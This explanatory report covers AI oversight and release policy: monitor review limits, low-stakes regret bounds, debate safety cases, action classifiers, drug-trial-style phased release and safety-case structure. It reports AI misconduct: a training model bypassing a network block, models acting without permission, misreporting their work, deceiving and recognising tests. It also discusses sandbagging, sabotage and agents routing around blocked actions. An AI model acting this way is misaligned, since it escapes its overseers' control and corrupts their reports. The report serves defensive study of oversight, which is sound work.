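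Human reviewers seem likely to make different mistakes from an AI monitor, but only if they examine the evidence for themselves. An employee who reads the monitor's summary of an action will miss whatever the summary leaves out. The number of actions is also a problem. At one minute each, reviewing a million actions a day would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

The company would therefore have to choose which actions people see. If the monitor selects them, employees never see the dangerous actions it misclassifies as safe, so their review adds no protection against the monitor's misses, however careful they are. A rule that sends every permanent deletion to a person would avoid this dependence, provided something other than the monitor identifies the deletions.

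## Separate standards for low-stakes and high-stakes actions

A rule that sends every permanent deletion to a person holds deletions to a stricter standard than other actions. Most of what the company's agent does, such as renaming files or creating accounts, is low-stakes because no single action can do much harm and staff can correct a mistake before the agent takes many more actions. A high-stakes action can do unacceptable or irreversible harm by itself. If a developer can tell the two kinds apart, a track record may be enough for low-stakes actions, and only high-stakes actions need evidence that takes more work to produce.

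### Why average behavior can be enough

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, set out the argument for low-stakes actions in 2021:

1. No small set of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behavior over a long period counts.
2. The developer keeps collecting data on the decisions that the system faces in use, and retrains it on them.
3. When the situations change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it.
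4. Each decision in the meantime can do only a little damage, so the whole adjustment costs little.

Distribution shift, a change between the situations in training and those in use, is one of the main reasons a track record can mislead. Under Christiano's assumptions, the developer only has to respond to the new situations quickly enough, without having to foresee them.

In its simplest form, the claim is that if each bad decision costs at most c, and the developer corrects the error within k decisions, one episode costs at most kc. Suppose the company reorganizes its folders and the agent starts misfiling documents, at a cost of at most one cent each. At a million actions a day, the error costs at most $70,000 if it lasts a week, and about $420 if it lasts an hour. But if one action can destroy a database worth $5 million, the bound is at least $5 million however fast the company responds.

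The formal version uses regret, which is the gap between what the system achieves and what a system that always did as its operators intended would achieve. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make, k the number of decisions before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. As Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe it, a perfect training objective would keep the total regret within the order of

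ρk√T.

The bound on total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions raise it only tenfold, and the bound on the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten.

The argument for this bound first splits the total regret into single decisions. If an ideal system took over from the real one after decision t, delaying the handover by one decision would change the outcome only by what the real system loses on the extra decision, which is at most ρ. Adding up these changes over all decisions gives the total regret. This reduces a long and complicated deployment to a series of separate choices, which is the kind of problem that online learning theory covers.

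In that theory, a learner adjusts its settings after each decision by taking a small step, of size η, down the slope of its loss. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, a step down the slope also leads toward the best settings. Whenever the learner does much worse than the best settings would, the step brings it measurably closer to them. The learner starts at most a distance D away, so this can't go on forever. If G is the steepest slope, adding up the steps gives

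regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

which equals DG√T for the best choice of η.

The proof fails for neural networks because their loss is not convex. It has many valleys, and the slope can lead away from the best settings. Christiano still expected a similar bound to hold in practice. He argued that if training can't find the best settings, this holds back well-behaved and badly behaved systems alike, and that any workable alignment method would have to make the well-behaved system about as easy to find as the badly behaved one. However, such a bound compares the agent only with the best agent that training can find. A company that replaced careful employees with the agent would want to know how it compares with them.

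The simple bound kc doesn't depend on convexity, but it requires evidence that someone will correct the error within k decisions by retraining the agent or switching it off. The company can get some of this evidence by planting harmless errors and timing the response.

### A safety case that depends on low stakes

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, show how the low-stakes assumption fits into a complete argument by sketching a safety case for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. It works for about 12 hours in a datacenter with no outside connection, doing what would take people one to two weeks. It then sends back a report like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter.

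The developers train the agent through debate and keep training it during use. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate at or below a level ε during use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

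The fourth claim is the low-stakes assumption. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as the most harmful thing the agent could do, then argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z such actions in one run. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, so that an average run contains ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the result depends heavily on Z:

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance that a run contains enough |
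|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% |
| 15 | 8% |
| 30 | About one in 4 million |

The developers can only estimate Z by thinking through how the agent might carry out sabotage. It is also doubtful that errors at different steps are independent, since an average error rate of 0.1% is consistent with an agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and sabotages every step of the next one. Retraining during the run would limit this sabotage if the debate process detects the bad steps.

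Errors in the training signal also add up. To account for them, Buhl and colleagues add the term ρε′T to the regret bound, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. For the company's agent, an error rate of 0.1% at one cent per error costs $10 a day indefinitely, which is tolerable only because ρ is so small.

In the sketch, the finished paper must meet a stricter standard than the steps that led to it. A specially trained checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate.

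Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the third and fourth claims both fail when a few errors can do great harm. Retraining would come too late to prevent the harm, and the agent might behave well in training but not in use. One of their ideas is to debate many candidate actions before the agent takes any, so that correction comes before the harm. They also write that current techniques can't make the argument strong even for low stakes. A major gap is that nobody knows how to confirm that a model isn't holding back during training to avoid having certain behavior reinforced.

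### What high-stakes actions need instead

Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, uses an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show why learning from mistakes is not enough. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, without knowing which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent finds out only after making an irreversible choice. It needs information from another source before it acts.

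Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to provide that information through adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as having no catastrophic failures in use while still doing the ordinary task well. In the experiment, a language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury, which was the harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

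The researchers trained the classifier on three successive kinds of attack: examples that contractors wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases of those examples, and rewrites that contractors made with a tool suggesting which words to change. They then tested it on about 100,000 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
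| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The classifier's low miss rate, about one in 1,200, came mainly from a very strict threshold. Rejecting a quarter of harmless passages hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could generate another sentence. A company can't discard a quarter of its agent's work so easily.

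Adversarial training about doubled the time an attack took, but a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in less than half an hour. Ziegler and colleagues also constructed failures more blatant than the contractors'. The test was too small to show whether training changed the failure rate on ordinary passages, since two misses in 2,447 gives a 95% interval of about 0.01% to 0.3%. The classifier was small even for 2022, and the researchers expected larger ones to do much better but still fail sometimes.

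The international standard IEC 61508, which engineers use for dangerous industrial equipment, allows some failures. It sets the permitted failure rate according to how severe an accident would be and how often the danger would arise without protection. The standard has four safety integrity levels. For protection that works continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. The company's limit of a 1% chance of failure a year is about one failure in 880,000 hours, which meets level 1 but not level 2. For software, the standard mostly prescribes more demanding development methods at higher levels, so a product's level doesn't measure its failure rate.

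### Sorting a million actions a day

Suppose 99.9% of the agent's actions are reversible. A sorter labels each action, allows those it labels reversible based on the agent's track record, and sends the rest to a stricter check. It mislabels one irreversible action in 1,000. The agent takes about 1,000 irreversible actions a day, so about one a day goes through under the weaker standard.

Most of these actions will be harmless. If the agent makes a bad choice in one action in 1,000, and its mistakes are unrelated to the sorter's, a bad irreversible action gets past the sorter about once in 1,000 days. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is 31%. To meet the company's 1% limit, the sorter could mislabel at most one irreversible action in 36,500.

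By the rule of three, supporting that figure at 95% confidence requires about 110,000 irreversible actions, all labeled correctly. The agent takes that many in 110 days. Without the sorter, the company would need 110 billion actions. The sorter reduces the number so much because the company multiplies two error rates, which is valid only if the errors are independent. A shared cause, such as the mislabeled database, would invalidate the calculation.

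The stricter check must also be very accurate. If one in 1,000 of the agent's irreversible actions is bad, reviewers will see about one bad action a day. To keep the chance of failure within 1% a year, they could miss only one in 36,500 bad actions, even if the sorter were perfect. Two employees could review the irreversible actions at one minute each, but no reviewer is likely to be that accurate.

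The company could instead make more actions reversible. If deleted files stay in storage for 30 days, a deletion is low-stakes as long as someone notices the mistake within that time. This doesn't work for everything, since nobody can take back a leaked password or an email that a customer has read.

### Approval rules for coding agents in 2026

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands, change files and publish code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked the user before every file change and command by default. The Decoder reports that many developers found this so disruptive that they switched off all the checks. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier examines each action before it runs and blocks those it flags as risky.

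gu-log (2026), a technology blog, lists four categories of action that auto mode blocks by default:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security
- crossing the boundary of the systems the user has marked as trusted
- bypassing review or affecting other people

The agent may install software that the project already lists, use standard logins and publish code to its own working branch. These rules depend on who owns a system and what the user intended, as well as whether the action is reversible. Past incidents at Anthropic show why these criteria matter. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

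In Anthropic's tests, as gu-log reports them, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the 95% interval is about 8% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The first of its two stages, used alone, missed 6.6% of the unwanted actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, the complete system would reduce false alarms from the first stage's 85,000 to 4,000, but it would miss more than twice as many unwanted actions.

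If the company's sorter missed 17% of irreversible actions, about 170 a day would go through under the weaker standard, instead of one. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's classifier flags unwanted actions rather than irreversible ones. The agent also looks for an alternative when an action is blocked. If it made three independent attempts at the same harmful result, each with a 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time.

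Even so, the classifier seems much better than people at this task. The website Hyrax reports a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each of the company's two reviewers would handle about 500 actions a day. If they caught 13.6% of the bad ones, they would miss more than 300 bad irreversible actions a year, so most failures would come from the approval step rather than the sorter.

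Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions might help. According to Hyrax, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some rejections presumably concern a plan's quality rather than its safety, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than permission requests.

In August 2026, Claude Code's auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Large organizations and API customers still had to switch it on, although Anthropic planned to make it their default too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that Claude Code was working without interruption for longer than before. When an agent works longer on its own, it makes more decisions before a person sees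 a mistake, which raises k.

### Harm that sorting single actions can miss

Several harmless steps can add up to a large harm. Over four days, the agent might give itself access to the backups, shorten the time the company keeps them, switch off an alarm and delete a database. Staff could easily reverse any of the first three steps, and a sorter that assumes the backups are intact would also label the deletion as reversible.

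One reply is to count the preconditions of a disaster as harms. If a $5 million loss requires 100 steps, the company can treat each step as costing $50,000 and correct the agent after the first few. With only four steps, each counts as $1.25 million and is no longer low-stakes. The company must also know what the steps are. It might be more practical to check the state of the system as well as the command, and to count a deletion as reversible only if a working backup exists at that moment.

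Many copies of an agent can repeat an error before anyone corrects it. If 1,000 copies share the company's work and an update gives them all the same fault, they can take 42,000 wrong actions in an hour, or 42 each. The k in the bound therefore has to count decisions by all the copies together. Starting with a few copies keeps k small at first, and a limit on the total rate works however many copies are running. With the earlier example's cap of 250 deletions an hour, a fault that lasts a day can cause at most 6,000 deletions, which staff can reverse in six hours.

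Buhl and colleagues rely on resets to keep one run from building on another. They warn that an agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same underlying system.

Feedback may also fail to reveal the harm. Suppose the agent sets up backups that finish without an error message but that nobody can read. Everything the company can see suggests that the agent did well, so retraining reinforces the mistake. No value of k limits the damage in this case, because retraining never corrects the mistake.

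Christiano recognized this problem in his original argument, where he wrote that a world of low-stakes decisions could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. In an interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, he compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions never seem to lead to anything and who can't find out why.

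Thorough checks on a random sample of actions can reveal some hidden harm. If staff examine one action in 1,000, and a fault affects 1% of actions, they will examine a faulty one after about 100,000 actions on average, which takes less than two and a half hours. They will recognize the fault only if the check measures what matters, which for the backups means restoring one and reading the files.

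The agent or the sorter can also ask for help when it is uncertain. Plaut and his collaborators proved that an agent can do nearly as well as a human mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible. They assumed that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are.

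Experiments with less ideal agents had mixed results. In a video game where researchers had moved the goal after training, several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations worked no better than asking for help at random. A simpler approach did better with language models. Researchers told 12 models to abandon a task if they could not rule out harmful consequences. Across 144 simulated tasks, on a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment didn't test whether a general reminder to be careful would have worked as well.

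Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking for help. The company would need other protections against it, such as rate limits and backups the agent cannot reach.

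## Phased release modeled on drug trials

Starting with a few copies of an agent limits the damage a new fault can do, but the developer then needs a rule for when to add more. Drug regulators have had such rules for decades. A company tries a new drug on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on thousands, and must show certain results before each increase. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an approval system for AI like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

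### How drug approval builds evidence

In preclinical work, the company tests the drug on cells and animals to look for toxic effects and choose a safe first dose. Three phases of human trials follow. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to a side effect that nobody in the trial had.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question | 95% upper bound on the unseen side effect |
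|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | 3% (100 people) |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? | 1% (300 people) |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Is it better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and is it safe enough? | 0.1% (3,000 people) |

The company then submits its results to the regulator, which approves the drug if the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients. A regulator might accept a cancer drug that damages the heart in one patient in 100, but not a headache pill that does the same. During postmarket surveillance, which follows approval, doctors and companies report side effects, and the regulator can order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

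The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in 1999, before it was clear that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. A later trial of about 2,600 patients did have a placebo group, and it showed that rofecoxib itself raised the risk. Those taking rofecoxib had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those taking the placebo, and the difference became clear only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

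At the rate in that trial, rofecoxib would cause about 7,200 extra events a year for every million people taking it. Even a harm this large is hard to detect from doctors' reports, because heart attacks are common anyway and a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

Drug approval is an intermediate standard because it accepts some remaining risk but sets in advance the evidence required before each increase in the number of people who receive the drug. That evidence comes from a smaller group and is used to infer that a larger group will do about as well. This inference assumes that the two groups are alike and that the trial lasted long enough for any harm to appear.

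In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation by the regulator's power to require tests and to refuse permission based on the results. They argue that the power to refuse makes the tests better. Firms test more because the regulator probably sets a higher bar than they would set themselves. A firm with other drugs in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

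### How many failures a larger stage can bring

Suppose people have used a model n times without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the next stage is g times larger, it has gn uses, so the expected number of failures is at most

gn × 3/n = 3g.

A tenfold increase in uses may bring 30 failures regardless of the size of the first stage, whether the increase is from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 100 million to a billion.

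This is an upper bound, and the actual number is probably lower. An observer with no other information might give even odds that a clean run will be followed by another of the same length. That observer would expect g failures in the next stage and would put the chance of at least one at g/(1 + g).

| Size of the next stage | Expected failures, upper bound | Chance of at least one, for this observer |
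|---|---|---|
| 1/300 of the clean uses so far | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| A third | 1 | 25% |
| The same | 3 | 50% |
| Twice | 6 | 67% |
| Ten times | 30 | 91% |

Thirty failures cost 30 cents if each is a misfiled document that costs one cent, but $150 million if each destroys a $5 million database. To keep the expected number of destroyed databases below 0.01, the developer would have to make each stage 1/300 the size of the one before, so the release could never grow.

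A developer can reduce the number of failures by releasing a model in stages and stopping after any stage in which it fails. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses. Releasing it for a million uses at once would cause about 100 failures. With planned stages of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million uses, the average falls to about four failures, because the model will almost certainly fail before it reaches the last stage. Doubling the number of uses at each stage, from 1,000 to about a million, lowers the average to about 1.5 but requires planning 11 stages instead of four.

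These averages hardly depend on the failure rate, as long as the release would eventually grow large enough to make a failure likely. For steps of a factor g, the average is about (g − 1)/ln g, or 3.9 for tenfold steps and 1.4 for doubling. Smaller steps bring it closer to one but never below it, because the developer stops only after seeing a failure. Phased release can therefore reduce small harms by a calculable amount, such as from 100 failures to four, but it does not prevent the first failure, even if that failure is a catastrophe.

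The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure by the end of the stage in which it happens. If the failures are like rofecoxib's heart attacks, the developer sees no failures in that stage and expands the release.

### The stages for an AI model

The stages of a drug trial translate to AI roughly as follows:

| Drug | AI model |
|---|---|
| Preclinical work | Capability tests and red-teaming in an isolated environment |
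| Phase 1 | Use by the developer's own staff |
| Phase 2 | Use by a small group of vetted outsiders |
| Phase 3 | Use by many customers, compared with customers who still have the old model |
| Approval | General release |
| Postmarket surveillance | Monitoring, incident reports and the power to withdraw the model |

Developers already do some of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use, outside use and incident response in turn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers internal use, outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and a forecast that applies Deployment Simulation to employees' coding sessions.

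The first stages are riskier for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, while someone might steal a model's weights. A model can also cause trouble during training. On September 20, 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got around a network block and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already stated that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. An approval system that began only at release would miss these risks.

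Researchers disagree about what a regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) bases its approach to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, on the FDA's oversight of high-risk medical devices. According to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*, the report suggests ways to reduce risk at each stage of the supply chain. The AI Now Institute (2024) considers the FDA's approach a better fit for finished applications, because nobody can list all the harms a foundation model might cause. For foundation models, it suggests drawing on financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

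*Certified Safe* argues that governments should seriously consider an approval process for frontier models (the most advanced ones), after several kinds of preparatory work. The 2024 report also notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. By the calculation above, this is reasonable for harms that people notice quickly and can correct, but not for irreversible ones.

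Laws on general-purpose AI have so far concentrated on the later stages. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. For high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act's rules resemble drug surveillance. Once they apply, companies will have to collect data on a system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

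Drug regulation also began with lighter rules. Carpenter and Ezell recount that a 1906 law let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but Congress required review before sale only in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness only in 1962. They think AI regulators could learn from lighter rules too, although they warn that the most severe harms might be hard to recover from. Requirements that apply after a product goes on sale are also hard to enforce. A study they cite, of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

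### Staged and withheld releases in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI initially released its new model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). An executive order had asked some developers to voluntarily submit new models for review.

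Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government asks for the most powerful models 30 days before release and does not plan to publish how it will evaluate them. The article points out that drug approval does not rely on secret methods. Before the order, Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) objected that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. A voluntary review also falls short of Carpenter and Ezell's definition because it lacks the power to refuse.

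OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, more cautiously than usual. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It slowed development until it had the safeguards its rules require, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1 it had concluded that Astra reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says such a model, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws and work out how to attack many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

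Access then depended on who the user was. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, got the full cyber capabilities. On September 3 a limited set of organizations got the model itself, and most paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Users of the free and cheapest plans had to wait, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

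The limit on cyber capabilities works like a prescription requirement because it restricts a dangerous product to qualified people. Expanding access from the first organizations to other paying customers looks more like moving between trial phases, but a gap of a few days leaves little time for harm to appear or for anyone to trace it to the model. A drug regulator would also decide in advance which results in the first group would prevent the expansion.

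The case of GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a failed trial. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off between making a model persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority. The model also showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

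OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it told users about its work. OpenAI's evaluation found that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, although the two did about equally well on most other alignment tests. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and doubts that OpenAI's precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

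GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. An outsider would need to know what rate of misreporting OpenAI decided to allow, and whether it chose that rate before seeing the results. Jain's description of the bar lists the kinds of failure but no rate.

GPT-6.2 is also more dangerous in some ways. In OpenAI's tests on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI still gave it to users of several paid plans at launch. To compensate, it tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help, which made the model less useful than GPT-6 even for permitted work.

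### Where the analogy is weak

A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and OpenAI saw more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6. Phased release partly addresses this problem because the model does real work in the later stages, so there is no artificial test to recognize. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a similar method for medical devices, called shadow deployment, in which a system handles real cases while doctors make the decisions without it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among several ways to confirm that a device works. These methods are much weaker against a model that misbehaves only once it has wider access, since each new stage gives it opportunities it did not have before.

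Patients also respond to a drug independently, whereas copies of a model share their flaws. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent for 30 days without a failure. Counting each company's day as a trial gives 30,000 trials and an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 trials. But a fault triggered by a particular date, or by an outage at a large cloud provider, would affect all 1,000 companies on the same day. For faults like these there have been only 30 trials, so the upper bound on the chance of such a failure is about 10% a day.

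Shared flaws are easier to repair, however. Nobody can take back a pill that a patient has swallowed, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct or stop every copy. OpenAI's Control Room system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. People still have to notice the problem and give the order. In the September 20 incident, Mint reports, monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. Developers can't correct or stop copies on other people's machines.

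Models also change much faster than drugs. Between September 3 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and two versions of GPT-6.2. If a harm took 18 months to appear, as rofecoxib's did, several models would have been replaced by then, and it might be impossible to tell which one had caused it. Strictly, every new version also resets n to zero. Customers also modify models, and Carpenter and Ezell note that further training or new tools can alter the risk of a model that a regulator has already examined.

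Medical regulators have faced the same problem. The FDA has final guidance on planned changes to AI devices, as The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) mentions. The maker describes in advance what it will change and how it will test each change, so it does not need a new approval every time. This approach suits routine updates better than a new model with abilities nobody anticipated.

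The people who bear the risk may not be in the trial. A patient who takes a new drug accepts some danger in the hope of a cure, but if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients there never agreed to the risk. Starting with trusted users also makes the early record especially unrepresentative. If the first 10,000 users are vetted security staff and one in 1,000 later users is a criminal, a first stage without failures gives almost no evidence about misuse in the second. The bound of 3g then no longer holds, because it assumes the same failure rate in both stages.

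Drugs can also harm people who don't take them, through addiction or the contagious side effects of a live vaccine. Regulators can respond by letting only certain people prescribe a drug, and Carpenter and Ezell observe that infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs to look for. OpenAI's limits on cyber capabilities resemble the restrictions on prescribing. But a developer that plans to lift such limits needs evidence from people who tried to misuse the model, which ordinary use by trusted customers cannot provide.

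Finally, AI trials lack agreed endpoints, the results that a trial sets out to measure. Drug researchers know to look for liver damage and have standard ways to measure it. Nobody has a comparable list of harms and measures for a general-purpose model. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Endpoints are easier to choose for a single application. The Progressive cites a 2026 study that used an endpoint any doctor would understand, the share of medical emergencies whose urgency a language model underrated. The share was 52%.

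Drug regulators often accept surrogate endpoints, which stand in for the outcome that matters. A cancer trial, for instance, may measure whether tumors shrink because measuring survival would take too long. AI evaluators can also use surrogates, with older models as a control group. In simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized attack on other companies' software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* also reports the institute's cautions that OpenAI's standard safeguards were absent and that the models may have realized the attacks were simulated.

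The comparison suggests that Astra is worse than its predecessors at staying within limits, but it doesn't show how often Astra would cause such an attack in use. Drug researchers can check surrogate measures against later deaths and illnesses, but AI evaluators have few real catastrophes to check theirs against. A developer could get a better control group by randomly assigning customers to the old or new model. Comparing the two groups would expose a harm like rofecoxib's if it fell on the customers. This method would work poorly for cyberattacks, because a criminal with the new model can attack customers in either group.

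## Combining partial evidence into one case for release

An AI developer with a tail estimate, a safety margin and several layers of defense has to combine them before anyone can decide on a release, much as a drug company submits its laboratory results and trial data to the regulator in one application. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers, among others, later adopted them.

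### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this agent has at most a 1% chance of destroying data beyond recovery in the next year". The developer divides this claim into subclaims that together imply it, then gives evidence for each subclaim and an argument that the evidence supports it. The argument usually relies on assumptions that the evidence does not test. Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram, and some attach a probability to each box.

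In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues adapt the method to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Their top claim is that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. The developer supports it in six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and the setting in which it will operate.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as the AI copying its own weights to an outside server.
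3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, for instance one agent and its monitor.
5. Estimate the chance that one part causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Estimate the chance that several parts cause one together.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for the last two steps into four types. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause the harm even without restrictions, and a control argument is that the restrictions in place prevent it from causing the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI would behave well even if it could cause the harm. A deference argument relies on the assessment of another AI system that people have good reason to trust. Developers can make inability arguments today, but Clymer and colleagues expect these to fail for systems that can automate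 half of all cognitive work, because such systems would probably have some dangerous abilities.

The fifth step depends heavily on how the developer responds to failed attempts. Suppose an agent keeps trying to sabotage the company. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 49% chance that staff catch it, and a 50% chance of failing unnoticed. Over 100 attempts, the agent has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company shuts the agent down the first time staff catch it, the chance of success falls to

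0.01/(0.01 + 0.49) = 2%.

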